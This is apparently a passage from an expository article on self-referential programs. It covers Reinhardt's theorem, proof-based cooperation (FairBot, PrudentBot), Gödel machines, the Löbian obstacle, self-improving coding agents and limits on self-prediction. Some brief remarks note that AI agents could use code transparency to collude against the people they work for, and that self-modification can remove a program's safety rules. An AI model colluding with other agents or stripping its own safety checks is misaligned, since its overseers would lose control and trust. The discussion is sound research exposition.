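| It knows the three principles above | $K\varphi$ for every instance $\varphi$ of them |
| It is truthful | $K\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$ |

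There are two further properties that the machine might have. It knows that it is truthful if $K(K\varphi \rightarrow \varphi)$ holds for every $\varphi$. It knows its own code if there is a particular number $e$ such that, for every $\varphi$,

$$K\big(K\varphi \leftrightarrow \ulcorner\varphi\urcorner \in W_e\big).$$

This formula requires only that $e$ be the number of a program that lists what the machine knows, so the number of a padded version would also satisfy it.

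### Why a machine can't have both

Reinhardt proved that no machine that meets these requirements has both properties. Alexander gives a short proof. Suppose a machine has both.

1. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence $\delta$ for which PA proves $\delta \leftrightarrow \ulcorner\delta\urcorner \notin W_e$.
2. Since $K\delta \leftrightarrow \ulcorner\delta\urcorner \in W_e$, it follows that $\delta \leftrightarrow \neg K\delta$.
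3. If $\delta$ were false, the machine would know $\delta$, and because it is truthful, $\delta$ would be true. So $\delta$ is true.
4. The argument so far uses finitely many axioms of arithmetic, one instance of the statement about the code, and one instance of truthfulness. The machine knows all of these, and it knows what follows from them, so it knows $\delta$.
5. By step 2, if the machine knows $\delta$, then $\delta$ is false. This contradicts step 3.

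The diagonal lemma alone can't produce a sentence $\delta$ equivalent to $\neg K\delta$, because $K$ applies to sentences rather than to their Gödel numbers. When the machine knows its own code, the lemma can produce $\delta$, because $K$ is then equivalent to a formula of arithmetic about Gödel numbers.

The argument uses the machine's knowledge of its own truthfulness only at step 4. If the machine is truthful but does not know it, steps 1 to 3 still show that $\delta$ is true, but the machine can't carry out step 3 itself, so $\delta$ is a truth missing from its list. Alexander points out that earlier proofs that a machine cannot know its own code assumed knowledge of truthfulness without stating it as a separate assumption.

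### Knowing that one has some code

Reinhardt also considered a weaker kind of self-knowledge. The two formulas below differ only in the order of the first two symbols.

$$\exists e\, K\, \forall x\,(K\varphi(x) \leftrightarrow x \in W_e) \qquad\qquad K\, \exists e\, \forall x\,(K\varphi(x) \leftrightarrow x \in W_e)$$

In the left formula, the machine knows of a particular program that the program lists exactly the numbers $x$ for which the machine knows $\varphi(x)$. In the right formula, the machine knows only that some such program exists. Reinhardt called the right formula the strong mechanistic thesis and conjectured that a truthful machine can know both this thesis and its own truthfulness.

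An example shows why the weaker knowledge avoids the contradiction. Let $\varphi(x)$ be "program $x$ does not list the number $x$", or $x \notin W_x$. Let $e$ be a program that lists exactly the numbers $x$ for which the machine knows $\varphi(x)$. If $e$ listed $e$, the machine would know $e \notin W_e$, and since the machine is truthful, $e$ would not list $e$. So $e \notin W_e$, and by the definition of $e$, the machine doesn't know this.

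A machine that knows both its truthfulness and the number $e$ can carry out this argument and conclude $e \notin W_e$, which is a contradiction. If it knows only that some such $e$ exists, it can conclude that there is a truth of this form that it doesn't know, but it can't identify it.

This shows how one argument fails but does not prove that the combination is consistent. Timothy Carlson proved Reinhardt's conjecture in 2000. His machine satisfies all the requirements above, allows formulas with variables inside $K$, and satisfies $K\varphi \rightarrow KK\varphi$, which means that whenever it knows something, it knows that it knows it.

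Carlson's proof divides knowledge into stages by replacing $K$ with many symbols $K^\alpha$, each for what the machine knows after time $\alpha$. The times are ordinals, which continue the counting numbers beyond infinity. The proof then has to collapse the stages back into a single $K$. Alexander (2013), in *Fast-collapsing theories*, explains that this requires an induction up to the ordinal $\epsilon_0 \cdot \omega$ and deep results about the structure of the ordinals. He proves a weaker result more easily, with an induction only up to $\omega \cdot \omega$. Like Carlson's machine, his knows that it is truthful and that it has some code, but it need not satisfy $K\varphi \rightarrow KK\varphi$, and it knows only some instances of the principle that it knows what follows from what it knows.

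### A machine that knows exactly which program it is

Alternatively, the machine can know its exact code and give up knowing that it is truthful. *A machine that knows its own code* (Alexander, 2018) uses the recursion theorem to build such a machine.

1. For every number $n$, let $\Sigma(n)$ be a set of axioms that includes the principles above except truthfulness, the axioms of arithmetic, and the statement that program $n$ lists exactly what the machine knows. For every axiom $\varphi$ in $\Sigma(n)$, $K\varphi$ is an axiom too.
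2. There is a program that lists everything that follows from $\Sigma(n)$, and one can compute its number $f(n)$ from $n$.
3. By the recursion theorem, some $n$ satisfies $W_n = W_{f(n)}$. So program $n$ lists exactly what follows from $\Sigma(n)$.
4. Let the machine know exactly what follows from $\Sigma(n)$ for this $n$.

The statement about the code in step 1 is false for most values of $n$. The recursion theorem provides an $n$ that makes it true. One can then check that the other axioms in $\Sigma(n)$ are also true. Everything the machine knows follows from these axioms, so the machine is truthful.

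By Reinhardt's theorem, the machine cannot know that it is truthful. We know it is truthful because we can check from outside that all the axioms in $\Sigma(n)$ are true, which the machine cannot prove from those axioms.

*The Rule of Global Necessitation* (Alexander 2012) describes the same idea as a restriction on a rule of logic. The usual rule of necessitation lets us infer $K\varphi$ once we have proved $\varphi$, as if the machine had access to all of our axioms. The restricted rule lets us infer $K\varphi$ only if the proof of $\varphi$ doesn't use certain axioms, including the truthfulness axiom $K\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$. That axiom is then true of the machine, but the machine can't use it. Carlson's result was harder because his machine has to know the axiom itself.

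### Several machines

A machine cannot know both its own code and its own truthfulness, though one machine can know both about another. Alexander (2019), in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, says that the first machine then "totally endorses" the second. In these terms, Reinhardt's theorem states that no machine totally endorses itself.

*Self-referential theories* (Alexander 2020) considers infinitely many theories that can all refer to one another, arranged in an order with no infinite descending chain. The theories can all be true while each gives an exact code for every theory, including itself, but states the truth only of those below it. They can also all be true while each states its own truth and that of the theories below it, and states that every theory has some code, but gives exact codes only for those below it. Neither is possible if the order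 has an infinite descending chain and the theories also contain basic facts about computable ordinals, the ordinals that a program can describe.

Alexander uses a similar result to argue against an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever more intelligent machines. He measures a machine's intelligence by the computable ordinals it can recognise as such, and proves that a machine always scores higher than any machine it totally endorses. If every designer totally endorsed the machines it designed, each machine would score lower than its designer, and the series would have to end.

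The argument's weak point is its assumption that the designer knows its design is truthful. Having the code is not enough for this, since a reasoner can have a truthful program's code without having a proof that the program is truthful, as Alexander's machine shows. A designer that has only tested its design, or trusts it for other reasons, does not endorse it in the required sense. Alexander notes another exception, in which two designers each write part of a new machine and keep that part secret from the other.

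## Cooperation and self-modification by programs that know their code

Two programs that can read each other's code can cooperate in a game where ordinary players have every reason not to. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players either cooperates or defects without seeing the other's choice. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, uses these payoffs:

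| A player's own payoff | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

Defecting gives a player one more point than cooperating, whatever the other player does. If both players defect for this reason, they get 1 point each, although they would get 2 each by cooperating. They play only once, so neither can build a reputation or retaliate.

Now suppose that each player submits a program instead of a move. Each program receives the other's source code as input and outputs C (cooperate) or D (defect). In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz called a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither player can get a higher payoff by submitting a different program while the other player's program stays the same.

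### Cooperating with an exact copy

The simplest cooperative program outputs C if its opponent's text is identical to its own and D otherwise. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, credits the idea to R. Preston McAfee (1984) and J. V. Howard (1988), and to Ariel Rubinstein and Tennenholtz, who later presented it again. Others have named the program CliqueBot. In Python, it is the self-recognising program from the section on the recursion theorem with different outputs:

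```
s = 's = %r\nt = s %% s\nprint("C" if open(0).read() == t else "D")'
t = s % s
print("C" if open(0).read() == t else "D")
```

CliqueBot needs access to its own code because the text it compares with its input includes the comparison itself. A program that cooperates only with some other program can quote that program's text. Many papers on these games give every program its own code as an extra input, but Oesterheld points out that the results don't depend on this input, since a program can compute its own code as a quine does.

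If both players submit CliqueBot, each gets 2. A player who submits any other text faces a defector and gets at most 1, so the pair is a program equilibrium. Two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium, since changing one of them can't make the other cooperate.

Adding a single comment is enough to end the cooperation. If one player adds a comment to both the last line and the string, the two texts differ and both programs output D. If the player adds it only to the last line, the altered program, like the self-recognising program, still accepts the original text. It cooperates while the original defects, and the player who added the comment gets 0.

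A CliqueBot written in Python and another written in C++ also defect against each other. A CliqueBot could include a list of acceptable opponents, but someone would have to choose them in advance.

### Cooperating on proof

A more flexible program would look at what its opponent does. It could simulate the opponent's response to the program's own code and copy it, but two such programs would simulate each other forever.

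*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a program that looks for a proof instead. FairBot cooperates if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that its opponent cooperates with FairBot, and defects otherwise. FairBot needs its own code to state what it is trying to prove. If PA proves only true statements about these programs, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

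FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates (CooperateBot) and defects against one that always defects (DefectBot). Vladimir Slepnev showed in an unpublished draft that two FairBots cooperate with each other, though one might expect both to defect because each one's decision seems to depend on a proof about the other's.

Let $A$ be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates with the second", and $B$ the sentence "the second cooperates with the first". As before, $\Box\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ has a proof.

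| Line | PA proves | Because of |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $\Box A \rightarrow B$ | the second program's code |
| 2 | $\Box B \rightarrow A$ | the first program's code |
| 3 | $\Box(A \wedge B) \rightarrow (\Box A \wedge \Box B)$ | a proof of both sentences gives a proof of each |
| 4 | $\Box(A \wedge B) \rightarrow (A \wedge B)$ | lines 1 to 3 |
| 5 | $A \wedge B$ | line 4 and Löb's theorem |

The last line follows from Löb's theorem, by which a theory that proves $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$ also proves $\varphi$. Since PA proves $A \wedge B$, each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, and cooperates.

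The result depends on which action requires a proof. If a program defects when it can prove that its opponent defects, and cooperates otherwise, then two copies of it defect against each other by the same argument.

The proof doesn't use the programs' exact texts, so the FairBots can be written in different languages. They can also search for proofs in different theories, as long as both contain a common theory strong enough for the argument.

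### PrudentBot

FairBot gets 2 against CooperateBot, although it could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if two conditions hold:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

The second condition needs the stronger theory PA+1, which is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. FairBot defects against DefectBot because PA doesn't prove the false statement that DefectBot cooperates. Showing that no such proof exists amounts to proving that PA is consistent, which PA can't do if it is consistent.

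The table gives the payoff to the program in each row.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

PrudentBot needs the test against DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues proved that if a program of this proof-based kind considers only how its opponent treats it, and PA proves that the program cooperates with FairBot, then it also cooperates with CooperateBot. This is because PA then also proves that FairBot cooperates in return, so the program treats FairBot and CooperateBot the same way.

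Barasz and colleagues consider whether it is wrong to exploit CooperateBot. They argue that almost anything can count as a CooperateBot in some contrived game. A cold virus, for example, could be said to cooperate by not mutating into something worse, but nobody feels obliged to repay it by infecting friends.

No program, including PrudentBot, is the best against every opponent, because for any program $X$, one can write an opponent that cooperates with every program except $X$.

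### Proofs of limited length

As described, FairBot may run forever, because its search never ends if the proof doesn't exist. Critch's FairBot$_k$ therefore checks only proofs of at most $k$ characters and defects if none of them shows that its opponent cooperates with it.

For large enough $k$, two such programs cooperate, rather than both searching up to the limit, finding nothing and defecting. Critch reports that all the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he asked about this got the answer wrong at first, or gave an invalid argument for it.

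His proof uses a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Let $p(k)$ be a statement about a number $k$, and write $\Box_k\varphi$ for "$\varphi$ has a proof of at most $k$ characters". Suppose a theory proves

$$\forall k\,\big(\Box_k\, p(k) \rightarrow p(k)\big).$$

Then, under a condition discussed below, the theory proves $p(k)$ for all $k$ above some threshold $\hat k$. If $p(k)$ is the statement that FairBot$_k$ cooperates with itself, the assumption follows directly from the program's code.

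The proof fits within the limit because it doesn't trace the search. A single general proof of length $N$ covers every $k$ above the threshold. The proof for a particular $k$ adds a step that substitutes the number, which takes about as many characters as $k$ has binary digits. If $k$ is $10^{100}$, that is 333 digits, so the proof has roughly $2N + 333$ characters plus a constant.

The condition is that proving a given proof exists must not require a proof too much longer than the original. Critch expects the required length to grow only in proportion to the original's in a well-designed proof system. He also extends the result to pairs of different programs that each cooperate if they find a proof that the other will, provided each allows longer proofs for opponents with longer code.

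The value of the threshold is still unknown. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) mentions a "repaired" version of Critch's cooperation argument and lists finding an explicit threshold as an open problem. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) formalises games between programs with limited proofs in Lean 4, a mechanical proof checker. Some of its theorems depend on an open question about proof length, and this dependence is explicit in their statements.

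### Objections to proof-based cooperation

**The search takes too long.** With an alphabet of 64 characters, there are about $10^{1806}$ texts of 1,000 characters, and no computer can go through them all. Barasz and colleagues concede this and claim only that such cooperation is possible, not that it is practical. Checking a proof is quick, so a FairBot could accept one from someone else, but it would then depend on someone supplying it.

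Caspar Oesterheld's alternative is a program that cooperates outright with a small probability $\varepsilon$. Otherwise, it simulates its opponent, giving it this program's code as input, and copies the result. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one cooperates outright and the others copy it. If $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the chain has 100 runs on average.

However, DefectBot can exploit this program with probability $\varepsilon$. With the payoffs above, DefectBot gets $1 + 2\varepsilon$ on average. As long as $\varepsilon$ is at most 1/2, this is no more than the 2 points for cooperating, so cooperation is still an equilibrium.

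**Different programs for cooperation may not cooperate with each other.** CliqueBot does not cooperate with any of the other programs. Oesterheld showed that four more flexible programs do cooperate with one another: FairBot, PrudentBot, his simulating program, and a program that cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. Because the simulating program sometimes cooperates even with DefectBot, PrudentBot has to be changed slightly to accept opponents that defect against DefectBot with high probability, not only those that always do.

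When FairBot plays the simulating program, FairBot cooperates if PA proves that the simulating program cooperates. The simulating program then cooperates too, because it either cooperates outright or copies FairBot. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that the simulating program cooperates.

**There are many equilibria.** Mutual defection is still one of them, and some equilibria favour one player. For example, let program $P$ cooperate with program $Q$ three quarters of the time, let $Q$ always cooperate with $P$, and let both defect against any other text. The player who submits $P$ gets 2.25 on average, and the other gets 1.5. Neither gains by switching to a different program, because it would get at most 1. Oesterheld's result doesn't settle which equilibrium the players should choose. Barasz and colleagues note that in games with several good outcomes, the counterparts of FairBot and PrudentBot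 face a bargaining problem that their proofs don't resolve.

According to Critch, FairBot cannot gain a point by printing D instead of C at the last moment, after its opponent has proved that FairBot cooperates. A program that would print D at that point has different code from FairBot, and the opponent would not have found a proof that it cooperates.

All of this assumes that each program reads the code its opponent actually runs. Barasz and colleagues call this perfectly reliable exchange of code the most artificial part of the setup.

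Language models let researchers test such games with programs that nobody designed in advance. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), models wrote the programs, some of which parsed the opponent's code before choosing a move. Levine warns that AI agents could use the same transparency to collude against the people they work for.

### The Gödel machine

Programs can also use their own code to improve it. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Schmidhuber co-wrote, describes it as the theoretical ceiling for self-improvement.

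The machine starts with a problem solver, which does its ordinary work, and a proof searcher. It also has axioms that describe its hardware, environment, rewards and costs, and initial state, including its initial code. The axioms are part of the initial state they describe, so they must generate some of the description, as a quine does.

The proof searcher looks for a rewrite program together with a proof that

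> the expected total reward is higher if the machine runs this rewrite program at time $t_1$ than if it does not.

If the machine finds and checks such a proof before $t_1$, it hands control to the rewrite program, which can change almost everything, including the proof searcher.

If the machine doesn't run the rewrite program, it keeps searching and may find a better rewrite later. The proof therefore has to show that rewriting now is better than waiting. Schmidhuber calls such rewrites globally optimal, but they are optimal only according to the machine's axioms and its measure of reward. If the axioms are wrong about the environment, a rewrite that the machine has proved useful may be harmful.

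A more practical problem is that most useful changes have no such proof. For example, an extra tool may improve or worsen the performance of a program that uses a language model, depending on how the model was trained.

### Trusting a successor

Löb's theorem causes another problem. Suppose a program takes an action only if it can prove in a theory $T$ that the action is safe, and it must decide whether to hand over control to a successor that uses the same rule and the same theory.

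To approve the successor, the program must prove that whatever the successor does will be safe. This means proving $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$ for every possible action, where $\varphi$ is the sentence "this action is safe". By Löb's theorem, $T$ proves this only for actions it already proves safe. So the program can't approve the successor's rule in general, even though it follows the same rule itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem, the Löbian obstacle, in 2013.

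Löb's theorem is useful for FairBot because FairBot's code guarantees that it cooperates whenever it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. By contrast, finding a proof that an action is safe doesn't make the action safe.

A program can prove more about a successor that uses a weaker theory. PA+1, for example, proves that PA is consistent. But if each successor used a weaker theory than the last, the line of successors would eventually end, as in Alexander's argument about machines that design machines. Some rewrites avoid the obstacle. A program that replaces a subroutine with a faster one may only need to prove that the two always give the same result.

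*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) proposes logics that avoid the obstacle. It leaves open whether agents that reason in these logics would still cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Testing instead of proving

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test. The system starts with one coding agent, a Python program that uses a language model to solve programming tasks. The agent has only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The language model never changes.

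Each round of the system has three steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring high scores and agents with few offspring.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, suggests an improvement and edits a copy of its own code to add it.
3. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks, and keeps it in the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

Agents with low scores can stay in the archive, because a change that doesn't help immediately may be useful to a later agent.

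After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agents developed better editing tools and ways to review their own work. The system did worse when the original agent made all the modifications or when each agent had to build on the latest version instead of choosing one from the archive.

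The scores come from the same benchmarks that guided selection, so they may be somewhat inflated. However, Zhang, Hu and colleagues report that the improvements also helped with other language models, benchmarks and tasks. The design assumes that an agent that gets better at programming tasks also gets better at modifying itself.

The agents read their code from files, so they don't need a quine. They can't edit the language model or the code that chooses parents and maintains the archive. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two other systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, that can also rewrite the procedure they use to modify themselves.

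### Is there a threshold for self-improvement?

In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang and colleagues compare self-improving AI with von Neumann's automata and conjecture that sustained self-improvement requires a program that can simulate itself. They call this ability introspection, but they mean only a computation.

By the recursion theorem, there is a program that obtains its own code, simulates it for at most $T$ steps, evaluates the result and outputs a modified version. The theorem doesn't show that a program needs this ability to keep improving, which is a conjecture.

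**From any introspective program, a chain of self-modifications leads to any given text.** The program in the proof accepts every change and goes through all possible data until it has stored the target text, which it then outputs. The result is weaker than it may sound, because none of the steps has to be an improvement. But it matters for safety. For any safety rule in the code, some chain of modifications removes it, so a rule that must always hold needs enforcement from outside the program.

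**A program that can make any change to itself needs a description of itself.** Zhang and colleagues assume that the program computes its own edits and isn't given its code. They argue that it must then be able to output its complete code, because one possible edit is to change nothing. It can't contain a literal copy of itself, so it must generate the code from a description.

This argument works if each modification produces a complete new text, but a program that changes one line in place doesn't need to reproduce the others. The proof also shows only that the program has a self-description, not that it simulates itself.

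**With a suitable evaluator and modifier, the program is a Gödel machine.** If the evaluator accepts only changes with a valid proof and the modifier searches for such proofs, the program makes the same rewrites as Schmidhuber's machine, so his optimality result also applies to it.

The paper's main equation also has a problem. It states that the program $\omega$ computes the same function as its modified version. This is a behavioural fixed point in Rogers' sense, so the modification doesn't change what the program computes, although it could still make the program faster. The argument needs a program that *outputs* its modified code, as the appendix describes, and Kleene's theorem provides one.

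None of these results is about whether a program improves when it changes itself. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that even their conjecture wouldn't guarantee improvement, which depends on how the program evaluates and chooses its changes. They also prove, using Rice's theorem, that no procedure can always recognise an improvement.

As evidence that current systems are below the threshold, Zhang and colleagues point out that many self-improvement loops stop making progress after a few rounds. They also discuss other possible causes, such as models' poor judgement of their own mistakes. The Darwin Gödel Machine gets its code from outside, so it doesn't meet the conditions of their theorem about self-description. Zhang and colleagues did no experiments of their own, and a direct test would have to compare systems that differ only in whether they can simulate themselves.

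## Why simulating oneself is not a cheap way to predict oneself

A program that has its own source code still has to find out what the code does. Getting the text is cheap, because the time it takes depends at most on the text's length. But the length of a text says little about how long it runs. These two lines would keep any computer busy for longer than the age of the universe:

```
i = 0
while i < 10**100: i = i + 1
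```

By Rice's theorem, no general method can work out a program's behaviour from its text. The most direct way to find out what a program does is to run it in an interpreter, and a program that does this with its own code simulates itself. The result is a prediction only if it arrives before the program produces its output.

### Running one's own code to the end

A program can get its own code, `run` it in full on the current input and return the result, where `run` stands for the instructions of an interpreter.

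```
read y
e := own code
r := run(e, y)
write r
```

The recursion theorem gives such a program, but it never halts. Suppose it halted on `y` after $t$ steps. By then the interpreter would have simulated all $t$ steps, taking at least one step for each. The program also needs some steps to get its code, so the run would take more than $t$ steps, which is impossible.

Each simulated copy of the program starts simulating another copy. Suppose getting the code takes 1,000 steps, and the interpreter needs ten steps for each step it simulates. The program starts simulating the first copy after 1,000 steps. That copy also needs 1,000 steps to get its code, which take 10,000 real steps to simulate, so the second copy starts after 11,000 steps. The third starts after 111,000 and the fourth after 1,111,000. Each copy runs ten times more slowly than the one before it, and none reaches its last line.

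This program could halt with any output without contradiction, because its output only has to equal itself. For example, an interpreter could recognise the program's text and immediately return 7. The program would then output 7, so the interpreter would be correct. But if the last line is `write 1 - r`, the output would have to equal 1 minus itself. No whole number does, so that program runs forever with any correct interpreter.

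### A simulation with a time limit

Limiting the number of steps ensures that the simulation ends, and Zhang and colleagues do this in their introspective program. Both Kleene's and Rogers' versions of the recursion theorem also apply without the limit, although Zhang and colleagues argue otherwise. Rogers' version needs the limit only if the transformation itself runs the simulation, since a transformation must always return a result. A transformation that turns a program $x$ into the text of the program "run $x$ on the input" always returns one, because it doesn't run anything.

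Here is a program with a limit:

```
read y
e := own code
r := run(e, y), stopping after 1,000 steps
if there is no result then write 0
else write 1 - r
```

If the interpreter again needs ten steps per simulated step, then in 1,000 steps the program can simulate at most the first 100 steps of its own run, which it has already taken. If getting the code takes 60 steps, the simulation repeats those 60 and then the first 40 steps of a second simulation, which cover only four steps of a third copy. The program produces its output after step 1,000, so the simulation doesn't get close to it.

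A larger limit doesn't help. With a million steps, the simulation covers 100,000 steps of a run that now takes more than a million. In general, a limit of $B$ steps and an overhead of $c$ steps per simulated step give

$$\text{steps covered} \le \frac{B}{c}, \qquad \text{steps in the whole run} > B.$$

Even an interpreter with no overhead ($c = 1$) would stop before the end, so the program above always writes 0 and never reaches its last line.

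The tenfold overhead is only an example. Jones points out that in Turing's original universal machine, the time needed to simulate one step can grow with the amount of data, because the machine may have to travel along the tape from the stored program to the current square and back. For interpreters that can follow a pointer in one step, the overhead is typically a constant factor that depends on the program. A program specialiser can also be applied to the interpreter and the program it is to run. For a simple language, the result is provably no slower than the original program. This removes the interpretation overhead, but the program's own steps must still be run.

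### Interpreters that run interpreters

A program can usefully simulate itself on a different input if its run on that input is shorter. The factorial program from the section on the recursion theorem does this:

```
read y
if y = 0 then write 1 and stop
e := own code
write y * run(e, y - 1)
```

This program always halts, since the input gets smaller each time. But when Jones and three colleagues implemented Kleene's construction in 1989, they found that computing $n!$ this way took exponential time rather than the linear time one might expect.

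This happens because the interpreters are nested. To compute $10!$, the program interprets its own run on 9. That run interprets a run on 8, so the first interpreter must interpret a second one. At the deepest level, ten interpreters run one inside another, and each multiplies the running time of everything inside it.

Suppose each call needs $a$ steps for its own work and the overhead is again tenfold. The call at depth $k$ then takes $a \cdot 10^k$ steps. The last column of the table gives the number of steps if a single interpreter handles all the calls.

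| Input | Stacked interpreters | One interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $11a$ | $20a$ |
| 5 | $111{,}111a$ | $60a$ |
| 10 | $11{,}111{,}111{,}111a$ | $110a$ |

Jones and his colleagues got the linear time by changing the language. Besides the constant `*` for a program's own text, they added an instruction `univ p d`, which runs program `p` on data `d`. The interpreter that ran every program in this language could carry out the new instruction by calling itself on `p` and `d`, so no interpreter had to interpret another. But even the shortest computation now runs at interpreted speed, as the table's first row shows. Jones describes the extension as somewhat inelegant and leaves open whether one can avoid stacking interpreters without slowing down every program.

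He suggests that, on a computer that can execute data as code, an interpreter could first translate a program into the interpreter's own language and then jump to the first instruction of the translation. This would add overhead once per program instead of slowing every step by some factor. The factorial program would then take linear time. The program that runs itself on its current input would still never halt, because a run of $t$ steps would have to contain another run of $t$ steps plus the translation.

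### A program that contradicts its predictor

A diagonal argument shows that no method can work out the output of every program much faster than running it. For some programs, examining the code might still be much faster than simulation.

Let $P$ be any predictor, meaning a program that takes a code and an input and tries to return the output, which is 0 or 1. Choose a deadline of $T$ steps, which may depend on the length of the input. By the recursion theorem, there is a program $D$ that does the following:

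```
read y
e := own code
r := P(e, y), stopping after T steps
if r = 0 then write 1
else write 0
```

$D$ contains the instructions of $P$ and runs them on its own code. It always halts, because it stops $P$ at the deadline.

| What $P$ returns for $D$ | What $D$ writes | The prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 within $T$ steps | 1 | wrong |
| 1 within $T$ steps | 0 | wrong |
| nothing within $T$ steps | 0 | late, even if it is right |

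No correct prediction of $D$ arrives within $T$ steps.

$D$ takes a little longer than $T$ steps, because it also has to get its own code and count the steps of $P$. If counting adds one step to each step of $P$, then $D$ takes about $2T$ steps, and a correct prediction takes more than about half as long as $D$'s run. With a clock that has less overhead, the fraction gets closer to one. The argument therefore rules out a general predictor that is much faster than the programs it predicts, but it doesn't by itself show that prediction must be slower.

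Without the deadline, this is the argument that the halting problem is undecidable. In *Uncomputability and free will*, Mandayam Nayakar and Srikanth (2012) use a similar argument to claim that free will must come from something uncomputable and outside physics. The argument doesn't support this claim, because it works even for a short program that has no will.

The version with a time limit goes back to Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns, who proved the time hierarchy theorem in 1965. Roughly, it states that a computer with enough extra time can solve more yes-or-no problems. The hard problem in the proof is to do the opposite of what a given program does within its time limit.

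The theorem leaves little difference between the time needed to run a program and the time needed to predict it. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (Aaronson, 2013) gives the example of programs that take $n^2$ steps on inputs of length $n$. The theorem rules out a general simulator for these programs that takes significantly fewer than $n^2$ steps, but there is one that takes $n^{2.0001}$ steps. For an input of a million symbols, $n^{2.0001}$ is about 0.14% more than $n^2$, although the theorem ignores constant factors, which matter more at that size.

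### Lloyd's deciders

People often don't know what they will decide until they have decided. In *A Turing test for free will*, the physicist Lloyd (2013) argues that this uncertainty follows from the nature of decision-making, whether or not the world is deterministic. He models an agent as a "decider", a Turing machine that takes the description of a yes-or-no problem and outputs yes or no, or runs forever. Because computers can in principle simulate the known laws of physics, he also applies his results to people and to a dog deciding whether to fight or flee.

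If a decider may take unlimited time, the halting problem shows that no method can predict every decision. Lloyd concedes that this may not matter in practice, partly because few short programs run for a very long time before they stop. He therefore gives every decider a time limit and counts a failure to answer in time as a no, as when a dog that hasn't decided to flee in time has to fight.

Let $f(d, k)$ be the answer that decider number $d$ gives to problem number $k$ within the limit. If some machine could compute $f$ within the same limit, another decider $g$ could answer each problem $k$ with the opposite of $f(k, k)$, since reversing an answer takes almost no time. As in the first proof about the halting problem, $g$ would have to give the opposite of its own answer when run on its own number. Unlike $D$, $g$ doesn't need to compute its own code, because it gets its number as input.

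Lloyd summarises his results as follows:

- No general method can determine whether a decider will reach a decision.
- Any general method for predicting time-limited deciders must sometimes take longer than the decider does.
- A decider that can simulate every other decider can't answer all questions about its own future behaviour.
- With a time limit, such a decider takes longer to simulate its decision than to make it.

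The word "sometimes" is essential in the second result because a diagonal argument gives one bad case for each method and shows nothing about the typical case. Lloyd also writes that predicting a decision takes, on average, at least as much computation as making it, but his proof doesn't show that. The last result has no "sometimes" either, and it holds for a step-by-step simulation, but a decider might answer some questions about itself in another way.

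Lloyd's test for free will has the same weakness. It consists of four questions that an agent answers about itself:

1. Am I a decider?
2. Do I decide by reasoning that a computer could simulate in principle?
3. Can I model and simulate, at least in part, my own behaviour and that of other deciders?
4. Can I predict my own decisions beforehand?

An agent that truthfully answers yes to the first three questions and no to the fourth will probably believe that it has free will. A thermostat fails because it can't model anything. Lloyd thinks an operating system meets the conditions, since it has to assign memory and processing time to itself as well as to other programs.

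According to Lloyd, anyone who answers yes to all four questions is lying. But his theorem shows only that an agent can't predict all of its decisions, and it may predict most of them easily. For years, Lloyd studied the menu at a restaurant in Santa Fe, felt that anything was possible, and then ordered the same half plate of chile rellenos. His wife always knew what he would order without simulating his brain.

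### Programs with short cuts

The diagonal argument shows that every fast predictor fails on some program, but not that a single program defeats every fast predictor. $D$, for example, is easy to predict without running anything. If $P$ never makes a mistake, it can't return a result for $D$ before the deadline, so $D$ writes 0 on every input.

One could add the rule "for $D$, return 0" to $P$. The improved predictor $P'$ immediately gives the correct answer for $D$, but the same construction produces a new program $D'$ that contains $P'$. Each further rule leads to another such program, so the predictor never becomes general, although it may eventually cover every program that anyone cares about.

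*Computational irreducibility and compatibilism* (Krumm and Müller, 2021) describes a machine that does slow, unnecessary work. On an input of length $n$, it computes the $2^n$th prime number and then halts without writing anything. For an input of 30 symbols, that is the 1,073,741,824th prime. A predictor that recognises the machine can skip this computation, because the output is always empty. It can even recognise infinitely many versions of the machine, each with a different number of unused internal states.

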